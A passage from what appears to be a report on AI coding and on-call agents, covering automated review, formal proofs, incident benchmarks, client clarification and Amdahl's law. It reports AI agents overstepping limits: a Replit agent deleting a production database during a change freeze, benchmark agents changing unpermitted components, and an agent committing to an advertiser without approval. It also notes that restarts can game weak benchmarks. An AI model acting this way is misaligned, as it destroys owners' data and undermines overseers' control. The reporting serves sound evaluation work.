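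They also leave out mistakes that someone catches before saving the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session records from a codebase written entirely by AI and found 15 such corrections in about 105 rounds of code generation. Eight were for faulty tests, four for faults in the program itself, and three for tests that the agent had failed to update. There is no comparable figure for people, who also correct themselves before saving. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova et al., 2026) examined two years of editor logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. The deletions include ordinary tidying and probably some repairs.

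### What automated review can catch

If people can't read all the code that agents write, other agents can review some of it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website.

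That result is useful because those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, though two-thirds of them still went uncaught. It also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that raises ten false alarms for every real bug could take more time than it saves, because someone has to decide which comments deserve a change. Public projects already contain many agent comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* collected 54,713 of them, written by three agents, from 341 Python projects.

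An automated reviewer can compare a change with the rest of the codebase and detect a missing check or an unsafe command. Like the agent that wrote the code, it has no access to unwritten agreements between teams. If the same model writes and reviews the code, the same wrong assumption may also affect both the code and the review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

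### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification offers a stronger check, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to trust the model or read the proof. He would rather have such a proof than have people review AI-generated code.

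Until recently, formal verification took years of expert work, which ruled it out for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

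Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can only try some of the possible inputs. A proof can cover every input up to a set limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system.

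For a library that reads photographs, a proof like this would show that no picture within the limit could crash the test program. It wouldn't cover whether the picture came out the right way up, parts of the library that the test program never uses, or a computer that behaves differently from the model.

A proof can also cover what a program is supposed to do, but only if someone states that precisely. In the Chicago case, Claude could have proved that each program matched its own team's description, and the emails would still have been wrong. To rule out the fault, someone would have had to specify that the date in the email must match the date the guest booked, and apply that rule to both programs together.

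## Support requests, incidents and on-call work

Agents can now sort incoming reports and search logs for the cause of a failure much faster than people can. They are less dependable at repairing a system while customers are using it. In an October 2026 test, the best agent succeeded in about 64% of its attempts. Companies that use agents for this work also require people to approve some repairs, so engineers still have to be on call.

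### From the report to the repair

The wrong date in Chicago is a typical support request. As an example of an incident, suppose the same invented company's confirmation emails stop at two in the morning. The evening before, the email team released a version that opens a new database connection for every email and never closes it. The database allows 500 connections, and once those are used up, no more emails go out. By the time someone looks, 3,000 are waiting.

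| Step | Wrong date in Chicago | Emails stop at 2 a.m. | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | A hotel writes to support | An alarm goes off | Access to the support inbox and the alarms |
| Judge its urgency | Four similar complaints, all American | No guest gets a confirmation | Past reports, and rules about what can wait |
| Reproduce the fault | Book a room in a Chicago test hotel | Unnecessary while the failure continues | A working copy of the system |
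| Find the cause | Two programs treat dates differently | The new version uses up the connections | Logs, code and recent changes from every team involved |
| Choose a safe remedy | Add a plain-date field | Go back to the previous version | Permission to change the live system, and knowledge of what depends on it |
| Tell the people affected | Write to guests with wrong dates | Warn hotels about late emails | Permission to write in the company's name |
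| Prevent a repeat | Test hotels in several time zones | Set an alarm at 400 connections | A record of past incidents, and approval for the extra work |

An on-call engineer already has most of what the last column lists, but someone has to set it up for an agent. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. The agent has its own account, access to the monitoring tools, a schedule and a folder of written instructions. One of its guides is 617 lines long and covers a single kind of bug. An engineer produced it by working through an incident with Claude, then having Claude write down the steps.

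### Sorting the reports

Triage suits agents when there are too many reports for people to read. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a system that sorts crashes of an Android app with tens of millions of daily users. About 300,000 crash reports arrive each day. Ordinary software groups them into about 3,000 clusters, of which roughly 800 pass the threshold for triage. For a typical crash, the system finds the line of code involved and the team that owns it, checks a list of known crashes, uses a language model to suggest the likely cause, and ranks the recent changes that might have caused it. A draft takes about eight minutes, compared with roughly four hours for triage by hand.

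The system calls the language model only twice per incident and uses fixed code for the other steps. When the system can't match a crash to a place in the code, it flags the cluster for a person so that the model doesn't guess an owner.

Conversations with customers are harder to sort because customers may not know which details matter. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated field and directs them to the right help. More than 90% of the cases it handed to a person needed one. It also handed over more than 90% of all the cases that needed a person, though it could still have missed almost a tenth of them. The agent classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the system it replaced, but that comparison used made-up scenarios.

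The number of cases that reach people depends on how many mistakes a company will accept. In a test on 1,247 security alerts, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that the best of five existing methods dismissed 40.4% of real attacks. A new method dismissed 3.1% and passed on 18.4% of all alerts for investigation. About 95% of the alerts it passed on were real attacks, but attacks were common in this test. If attacks are rarer at an ordinary company, investigators will spend more of their time on false alarms.

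A falling share of escalated cases can also be misleading. *SiriusHelper* (2026), which covers a support assistant for users of data platforms, reports that fewer conversations now end in a ticket for the engineers. That is an improvement if the assistant solved the users' problems, but some users may have given up.

Anthropic's on-call agent follows written rules to judge urgency. Under one example rule in *Claude on call*, the agent wakes the engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release, and otherwise leaves a note. A rule like this would catch the emails stopping at two in the morning but miss the wrong date in Chicago, because in that case every email was sent successfully. An agent could catch the wrong date only by reading the complaints and noticing that all four came from American hotels.

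### Finding the cause

In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence from logs and measurements. On New Year's Eve, some requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail. Claude found the error in the code that handles images, then opened several failed requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude looked up when those accounts had been created, found roughly 4,000 similar ones, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the error as an ordinary bug without calling in the abuse team.

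Claude did this with a lot of help. Palcuie had written instructions on how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and Claude also had a file on where to find the company's data.

Claude was much worse at telling causes from coincidences. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When they lose those results, they redo the work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude said traffic had grown and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says that a note in the standing instructions fixes this mistake, but that Claude will make the same kind of mistake in other situations. The booking company's agent could easily do the same, since a database with no free connections looks like one with too many customers.

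Agents make similar errors in tests on recorded failures. In OpenRCA, an agent gets the measurements and logs from a failure and has to find the cause. Half an hour of this data comes to about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to write programs to search it. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the agent often doesn't examine some of the files and tends to choose the first oddity it finds as the cause.

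Agents that investigate an incident for longer don't necessarily diagnose it better. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can name the components responsible for each of 59 recorded incidents. In one, customers can't reach a shop's website because of a network rule, and the correct answer is that rule. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any true cause, and loses points for naming anything extra. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add side effects of the failure to their answers.

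An agent that can run experiments can distinguish causes from coincidences. This is probably much of the reason Claude succeeded in two hours with the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, where it could test each guess on the jobs themselves. The engineer chose the problem and supplied a little text and access to the machines. Anthropic picked this example to publish, and Palcuie's account of repeated failures also comes from Anthropic.

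Anthropic's on-call agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, an engineer's colleague reported at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new setting that morning, and that it was safe to switch the setting off. The engineer asked the colleague to do so, and Claude checked that the tests were back. The engineer says this would once have taken about an hour at a laptop.

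### Repairing a running system

Agents have improved quickly at repairs. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of a set of reliability problems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that by spring 2026 the best agent could repair 83% of 34 problems taken from ITBench and a similar test, AIOpsLab.

Some of those early problems were too easy to pass. In AIOpsLab, a repair passes if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench, it passes if the alarm stops. Clark and colleagues note that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems just by restarting things repeatedly. At the booking company, a restart would close all 500 connections and silence the alarm, but the emails would stop again the next night.

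SREGym tests agents on 90 problems in live systems and checks both the diagnosis and the repair. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting both right in 60.7% of runs, or 53.7% when the runs included brief, unrelated disturbances. Agents usually pursued the first plausible anomaly they found, even if it was one of these disturbances. They still repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, because they recognized the symptom or kept trying. When a disk was failing, none of them checked it, and all blamed the application.

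Claude Code succeeded in only 28% of runs on 13 problems of types that earlier tests had left out. It succeeded in 49% of runs when disturbances were added to the same problems, which should have made them harder, so 13 problems are probably too few to show how weak it is on these types.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 20 repairs. Each agent had an hour to repair a business application or a workplace chat system while simulated customers kept using it. After the agent declared the repair finished, the benchmark monitored the system for three minutes, restarted the service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had changed only what it was allowed to change. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 64% of runs on its best setting and 59% averaged over all settings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 44%.

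The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. They made every necessary change in 55% of runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by making another change after completing the repair.

An agent could mishandle the two-in-the-morning failure by doing too little or too much. Restoring the previous version of the email program is the right repair, but 3,000 emails are still waiting, and the agent has to check that each is sent exactly once. If it also raises the database's connection limit instead of waiting for the repair to take effect, it may cause a new problem.

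Letting the models reason for longer helped little. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% on the lowest setting to 43.8% on the highest, while the cost more than doubled. An attempt still costs only a few dollars, so reliability is a bigger obstacle than price. Fu and colleagues cite a test of database repairs in which human specialists safely fixed 93.4% of problems and the best automated system fixed 17.9%.

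In all these tests, someone tells the agent there is a problem. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead left agents to notice problems themselves from a stream of alarms, with about 60 faults per run and around six active at a time. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alarms and finding causes. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended on their own.

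Those results are weak evidence about the best agents, because Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models and gave them less than two minutes at a time. Sixty faults in an hour is also more than most companies have. But the same agent did better with five or ten faults per run, which suggests that agents have trouble keeping several problems separate.

### Telling people and preventing a repeat

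Writing summaries is one of the easier tasks to hand over. Palcuie has Claude condense hundreds of messages into a paragraph for the next engineer on duty, and calls this probably the simplest benefit available. Anthropic's build team has an agent that posts a regular status report for the whole company. The report took several attempts to make readable, because colleagues had their own ideas about what they needed to know.

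After an incident, engineers usually write a postmortem, an account of what happened and how to prevent it. Claude can assemble the timeline, but Palcuie finds that it settles too quickly on a single cause. It can't explain, for example, why nobody ever tested the backup database. He has it mark uncertain points, and the document becomes official only when people have resolved them. Otherwise a wrong explanation can spread through the company, and agents may later treat it as fact.

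Prevention can also be a very large job. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes for API errors. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years, or a little over a working day per fix. Anthropic says fixing other people's bugs is slow because it requires a lot of unfamiliar context.

People probably did more than oversee the project as a whole. According to *Claude on call*, every change at Anthropic has a named human owner and needs approval before it is merged. If each approval took 15 minutes, 800 approvals would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is still a small fraction of four years. But this is another success that the developer selected, so it doesn't show how often similar projects fail.

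### How many incidents agents close

Microsoft has published the largest figures. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported in April that the company's agent had handled more than 35,000 internal incidents on its own in nine months and saved over 50,000 hours, or about 1.4 hours per incident. In one product group, 89% of engineers' responses to the agent's diagnoses were positive.

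By August, the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without human intervention, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). Half of 1.5 million would be more than twenty times the April figure. Use of the agent may have grown very fast, or the later count may include smaller events. The 50% may also be the rate for the best service, with the average well below it.

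Some of this work is simple. One Microsoft engineer praised the agent for handling requests for more computing capacity, which people used to process by hand. Another product group cut its average time to contain an incident from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. Much of the 40.5 hours was probably waiting, since people rarely work on one incident that long without a break. All these numbers come from pages that promote the product.

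### What agents can't do and what they may not do

An agent can fail to repair a system because it lacks the ability or because the company hasn't allowed it to try. Better models help with ability, but the company's permission depends on how much damage a mistake could do and who would be held responsible.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the data a live service depends on, during a freeze on all changes. The agent had been told not to change anything, but its task seemed to require a change, and it had the credentials to make one. Its judgment was poor, but it could not have deleted the data without those credentials.

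Written rules are therefore a weak safeguard. In *Incident-Arena*, agents changed something that wasn't on their permitted list in 448 of 1,948 failed runs. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped their limits in more than half of runs.

Companies respond by restricting access. Anthropic's starter kit for building an on-call agent can read data but not change anything. When Anthropic's own agent has a fix, it usually submits a pull request, which the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent may raise or lower the share of users who get a new feature during a gradual rollout, a change that is easy to reverse. Microsoft also uses approvals and limits each agent's access according to its role.

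These limits reduce how much time an agent can save. If it finds the cause of the email failure by 2:04 but isn't allowed to restore the previous version, an engineer has to wake up anyway. She gets back to bed sooner, but she still has to be available all week.

An agent can also seem incapable when it only lacks access. If it can read only the booking program, it will never find the cause of the Chicago fault, however good it is, because half of the cause is in the email team's program. The company could let the agent read both programs with little risk, but if the agent could also change both, one mistake could break more.

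Companies would still be responsible to their customers even if agents stopped making mistakes. The hotels have a contract with the booking company, and they will expect someone there to explain why guests arrived on the wrong day. An agent can draft the apology and list the affected bookings, but a manager may still want to decide whether to offer refunds, because that affects the company's money and reputation.

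In his March 2026 talk, Palcuie said that Claude could not take over on-call work and that his team was still hiring. He also worries about what will happen as Claude improves, because engineers learn to handle serious failures by dealing with easy ones first. If agents handle all the easy failures, the engineer called in when an agent can't fix something may have no experience of fixing failures.

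## Deciding what to build and coordinating with other people

Agents can now do much of the research behind a decision about what to build. They can read users' requests, question a client and compare designs. In a test with simulated clients, the best model went on to deliver working software for 67 out of 100 jobs. Agents are less reliable at recognizing when a decision is somebody else's to make. Companies also keep some decisions for people because someone has to be accountable for them, and better models alone won't change that. How many working hours those decisions need is much less certain.

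### Two teams and one interface

Suppose hotels ask the invented booking company to let guests change the dates of a stay online. The booking team can build the web page alone, but changing a stay also changes the hotel's invoice, which the accounting team's program produces. So the two teams need to agree on an interface, the form in which one program passes data to another. They must decide what the booking program sends when a guest changes dates and what happens if the message never arrives.

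The table separates information work, which anyone with the right access could do, from the parts that need somebody's authority or trust.

| Part of the work | Information work | What depends on authority or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what hotels need | Read 60 requests and count what they ask for | A hotel owner admits on the phone that she mainly wants fewer cancellations |
| Settling unclear requirements | Notice that no request says whether a moved booking keeps its old price | Someone entitled to set prices picks a rule |
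| Choosing a design | Compare sending the whole booking again with sending only the new dates | Little, unless the teams disagree |
| Negotiating with accounting | Estimate that accounting needs two weeks to adapt its program | Accounting promises two weeks in February, and the booking team believes it |
| Setting priorities | Estimate how many hotels would pay for the feature | The head of product puts it ahead of a faster search page |
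| Taking responsibility | Trace a wrong invoice to the program that caused it | A named person answers to the hotel and can approve a refund |

An agent that could read the requests and both programs might prepare most of the middle column in an afternoon. Getting the two weeks from accounting is harder. The accounting team is about to close the year's books, and two years ago the booking team removed a field earlier than promised. The accounting manager agrees to February only after the booking manager, whom she has known for years, offers to keep supporting the old format until then. An agent could draft that offer, but accounting has little reason to rely on it unless it comes from someone with the power to keep it.

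A company could let an agent make some decisions without asking, such as choosing a message format, as it already does with junior engineers.

### The argument that this work will stay with people

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that agents will leave most of this work to people however good they get. Their argument has five premises:

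1. Software work has three layers: deciding (framing the problem, specifying and planning), executing (designing and writing the code) and delivering (testing, integrating and maintaining it). People move back and forth between them.
2. AI has compressed the executing layer and left the other two largely unchanged.
3. Deciding resists automation because it requires thinking about users, markets, the company's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones.
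4. Delivering resists automation because people have to be accountable for what they ship. Even if AI becomes reliable, society can keep people accountable through norms, law and policy.
5. Deciding and being accountable both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which people need time to build.

If this is right, making the executing layer instant and perfect would now change little. Narayanan and Kapoor also use this argument to explain why AI has caused few layoffs, which a later section covers.

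### Whether AI has sped up only the coding

Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, as evidence that the other layers slow development. The study found that agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), discussing the same study, gives 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

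These figures fit the argument, but they don't show where the bottleneck is. Most of the drop occurs between lines of code and pull requests, before a reviewer has seen anything. With eight times the code in 1.65 times as many pull requests, the average pull request is about five times as long, and some of that length may be padding. The number of releases is also a rough measure of what reaches users, because a release can contain one change or many.

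Delivering and deciding both include a lot of information work alongside the parts that need authority, so the three layers don't separate what agents can do from what they can't, either. Delivering includes testing and maintenance, and agents already write tests, diagnose failures and repair some running systems. Deciding includes information work such as reading the hotels' 60 requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that writing code was never the bottleneck, since developers spend so little of their time on it. But a task can take little of anyone's time and still hold everyone up. If the accounting team can't start on the date changes for three weeks, the booking team waits three weeks for two weeks' work.

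### Asking the client

The premise that deciding what to build is hard to automate is partly a claim about ability, which researchers can test. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can settle unclear requirements. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can ask a client, played by another model, as many questions as it likes. It then has to build the software with no further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every acceptance test on 67% of the jobs, while the other eight models did so on between 39% and 63%.

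GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, succeeded on 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap caused by the incomplete request.

The test made it easier to get questions answered than it usually is. The agents had instructions to clarify critical details, the simulated client knew every answer, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. By contrast, the booking company's hotels may never have thought about whether a moved booking should keep its old price. Two of them could easily give opposite answers, and someone would still have to decide which one to follow.

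Real clients also seem to work out some of what they want as they go. In the conversations behind the tasks, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. An agent that asked all its questions at the start might get confident answers that the client later changed.

### Choosing what to try next

Most of the evidence on choosing between options comes from AI research, which differs from product work in important ways. Anthropic suggests that AI may lack good research judgment only for a time, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes. If so, and if the same holds for product decisions, much of the work of deciding what to build could shrink too.

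Anthropic supports this with a study of real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

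This sample strongly favors the models because it contains only moments where the researcher had gone wrong. A colleague picked at random might also have beaten the researcher's choice quite often. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

If the 64% and the 20% held for all decisions of each kind, the researchers would have to take a wrong turn at about two decisions in three for a model to match them overall. The real balance is unknown, because many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments.

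*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this kind of selection by giving models and people the same eight AI research problems from the start. The model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The human standard was the best attempt on each problem among 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

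In this test, someone else had chosen the problem and a score that showed progress quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the two models they tried were only 49% and 40% as efficient as usual, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether an improvement was real. The strongest people began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this.

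Companies can rarely tell quickly whether a product decision was right. The booking company might wait a year to see how many hotels left, and even then it couldn't be sure how many would have left without online date changes.

Choosing between proposals is closer to a manager's job. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, included management tasks in which models picked one of several proposals for a fix and were graded against the original manager's choice. More recently, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with an experienced researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

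Before discussing the proposals, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments they still felt strongly about after talking to a colleague, and the 77% figure comes from pairs of proposals with an especially large gap in quality. For many ordinary decisions, experts may have no settled opinion for a model to match, and people hold meetings partly to reach one.

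### Recognizing whose decision it is

Researchers have also tested agents among simulated colleagues. An early example, TheAgentCompany, simulated a software company with internal websites, code, chat tools and coworkers. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that such companies contain only what the tasks need. They lack employees who each see a different part of the business, and they lack a history of past operations, so no coworker could remember an earlier mistake, such as the booking team removing a field too early.

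*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that are technically easy but made difficult by the people involved. An agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, among coworkers with their own roles, authority and goals. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, solving 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% all three times. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the checks that depended on the agent's relationship to other people.

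In one task, the agent reschedules a local television show. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule correctly, but in two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The booking company's agent could similarly tell hotels to expect date changes in March before accounting had decided whether it had time.

With more reasoning, agents had 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to refrain from something. When Barres and colleagues asked five other models whether an agent had handled its day well, four approved most of the runs that had failed.

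The scores probably understate how well agents would do in an average job, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who did some of the same workdays scored well below the average agent on most checks, but about the same on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. These professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time. Someone who had worked there for years would presumably do much better.

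Models seem to be getting better at finding out who knows what. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) took 18 customer-service tasks and divided the necessary knowledge and authority among six simulated people. All four models succeeded less often than when one person, known to the agent, held everything, though the difference was clear for only two of them. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still succeeded 65% of the time. Failures caused by missing information fell from 37 to 10 across the range of models, while failures to carry out the right action barely changed. Real colleagues should be easier to deal with in one respect, since the simulated people never told the agent whom else to ask.

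Agents have also had trouble coordinating with each other. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each built a feature that might conflict with the other's. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent building both features. Even when they communicated well, the agents sometimes didn't do what they had agreed to do.

Those models are now old, and newer ones can direct many subordinate agents. But those agents all work for the same user and can share all their information. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) tests a situation more like the one between booking and accounting, where each agent has a different owner, and evidence and authority are divided between them.

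### How much time responsibility takes

Accountability is the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that depends least on what AI can do. Customers will want a person to answer for mistakes, as with the wrong dates in Chicago, and a law could require one. Developers seem to accept this. In the 2026 survey by Ververs and colleagues, agent users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, and 83% thought a person should decide, either mainly or entirely, what counts as an acceptable result for a task.

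But responsibility doesn't require a fixed number of hours. A head of engineering already answers for code she never reads. At the company that He and colleagues followed, people began reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, though the company presumably remained just as responsible for its product.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who is responsible for the load and controls the machine that lifts it. But a building site with a crane needs far fewer people to lift things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to grow, perhaps enough to increase the number of engineers. That is a separate argument about the market, which the three layers alone don't establish.

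Their claim that people will move on to harder decisions has a similar gap. If every booking company's agent can design a good interface, the companies may compete on which countries to enter next. That decision could be worth more than a hundred interface designs and still need only a few people to make it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it. That is a good reason to spend time on checking now, but it gives less support to predictions about future models because it describes a limit of current ones.

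### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People can take responsibility sensibly only if they understand the system, and much of what they know about it isn't in the code. Bakal explains that agents lack this knowledge because their models are trained mostly on public code. That training covers the conventions of open-source projects but not a private company's reasons for a design, its release procedures or its teams' habits, and more training on public code can't supply them.

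An agent without this knowledge tends to guess. It breaks one rule, an engineer corrects it, and then it breaks another. Senior engineers make a disproportionate share of these corrections because they know the most rules. The failed attempts and corrections also fill the agent's context window, which can make its later work worse.

Written instructions help only some of the time. Bakal cites one study in which instruction files in the codebase cut agents' running time by 28% and their token use by 16%. In another, such files lowered the share of tasks that agents completed and raised costs by more than 20%. The files and tasks probably differed a lot between the two studies. In a third study, only 14.5% of 2,303 instruction files included security or governance constraints.

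Bakal proposes breaking the knowledge into small packages, each specifying an agent's task, tools and limits. Yahoo, where Bakal works, has written 87 of these. In an anonymous survey, 67 of its engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week. These are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal designed the method they were judging.

Saved memory has much the same strengths and limits as written instructions. If an engineer tells the agent that accounting needs a month's notice before any field changes, the agent can store that and read it before the next job. An agent with access to old messages might also find the argument about the field that was removed too early. But it can't store what nobody said or wrote, such as the accounting manager's private opinion of the booking team. A stored rule can also go out of date without anyone noticing.

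Agents can also help people build their own understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite recorded coding sessions in which users' most common request was for help understanding existing code (19% of requests, compared with 13% for generating new code). They use this to show that real engineering differs from handing everything to an agent. It also suggests that agents may be reducing the time people need to understand code, which would weaken the premise that this time can't shrink.

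### Asking a colleague or asking an agent

Engineers have traditionally picked up much of this knowledge by asking each other. One employee quoted by Anthropic says that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running, and that each favor made colleagues a little more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favor, but the employee sees each request as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

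One remark doesn't show how common this is, but the loss could matter in a negotiation. The accounting manager accepted a promise partly because she knew the person making it. If engineers on both teams ask agents about each other's programs, they will interrupt each other less, but they may know each other less well when they next need two weeks of someone's time.

Some developers find an agent as easy to work with as a person. Ververs and colleagues asked agent users how good a joint understanding they had ever reached when programming with another person and when programming with an agent. Of the 140 whose answers could be compared, about as many had reached a better understanding with an agent as with a person. Those who had reached a better understanding with a person had, on average, more pair programming experience.

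## How to get from faster coding to a faster job

Faster coding speeds up an engineer's whole job by less than it speeds up the coding, because meetings, investigations and decisions take as long as before. If writing new code takes 14% of the week, even instant coding would make the job only 1.16 times as fast. If coding also includes debugging and testing, and takes 53% of the week, the limit is 2.13 times. These limits hold only if people keep doing the same mix of work, and heavy users of agents don't. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024. By one estimate, the gain in researchers' whole output there is about 2.5 times, but some of the estimator's colleagues disagree.

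### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from speeding up one part of a system is limited by that part's share of the total running time. *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding* gives the example of a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Using pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, which is 15 times as fast, but the total time only falls from 60 minutes to 46, so the whole recipe is about 1.3 times as fast.

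For a job, let the work take one unit of time before AI. Coding takes a share p of it, and everything else takes 1 − p. If an agent makes coding s times as fast, coding takes p/s and the rest stays the same, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The invented Chicago repair took ten hours, two of them on code and tests, so p is 0.2. If an agent cuts those two hours to half an hour, s is 4 and the whole repair takes 8.5 hours, making it 1.18 times as fast. These hours include only people's time, so if the agent runs for forty minutes while the engineer answers email, only the time she spends instructing it and reading the result counts.

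As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). The table shows this ceiling for three of the coding shares from the surveys covered earlier.

| Coding share before AI | What counts as coding | Coding 2 times as fast | 4 times | 10 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (Microsoft) | Writing code for new features | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 32% (Sonar) | Writing new code and improving existing code | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
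| 53% (SAP) | Writing code, debugging and running tests | 1.36 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 2.13 |

An agent that makes coding four times as fast therefore makes the whole job 12% to 66% faster, and much of that range comes from how coding is defined. The last row also assumes that the agent speeds up debugging and testing as much as writing code. In the first row, going from coding ten times as fast to instant coding saves almost no time. Cutting a tenth off all the other work would save about six times as many hours.

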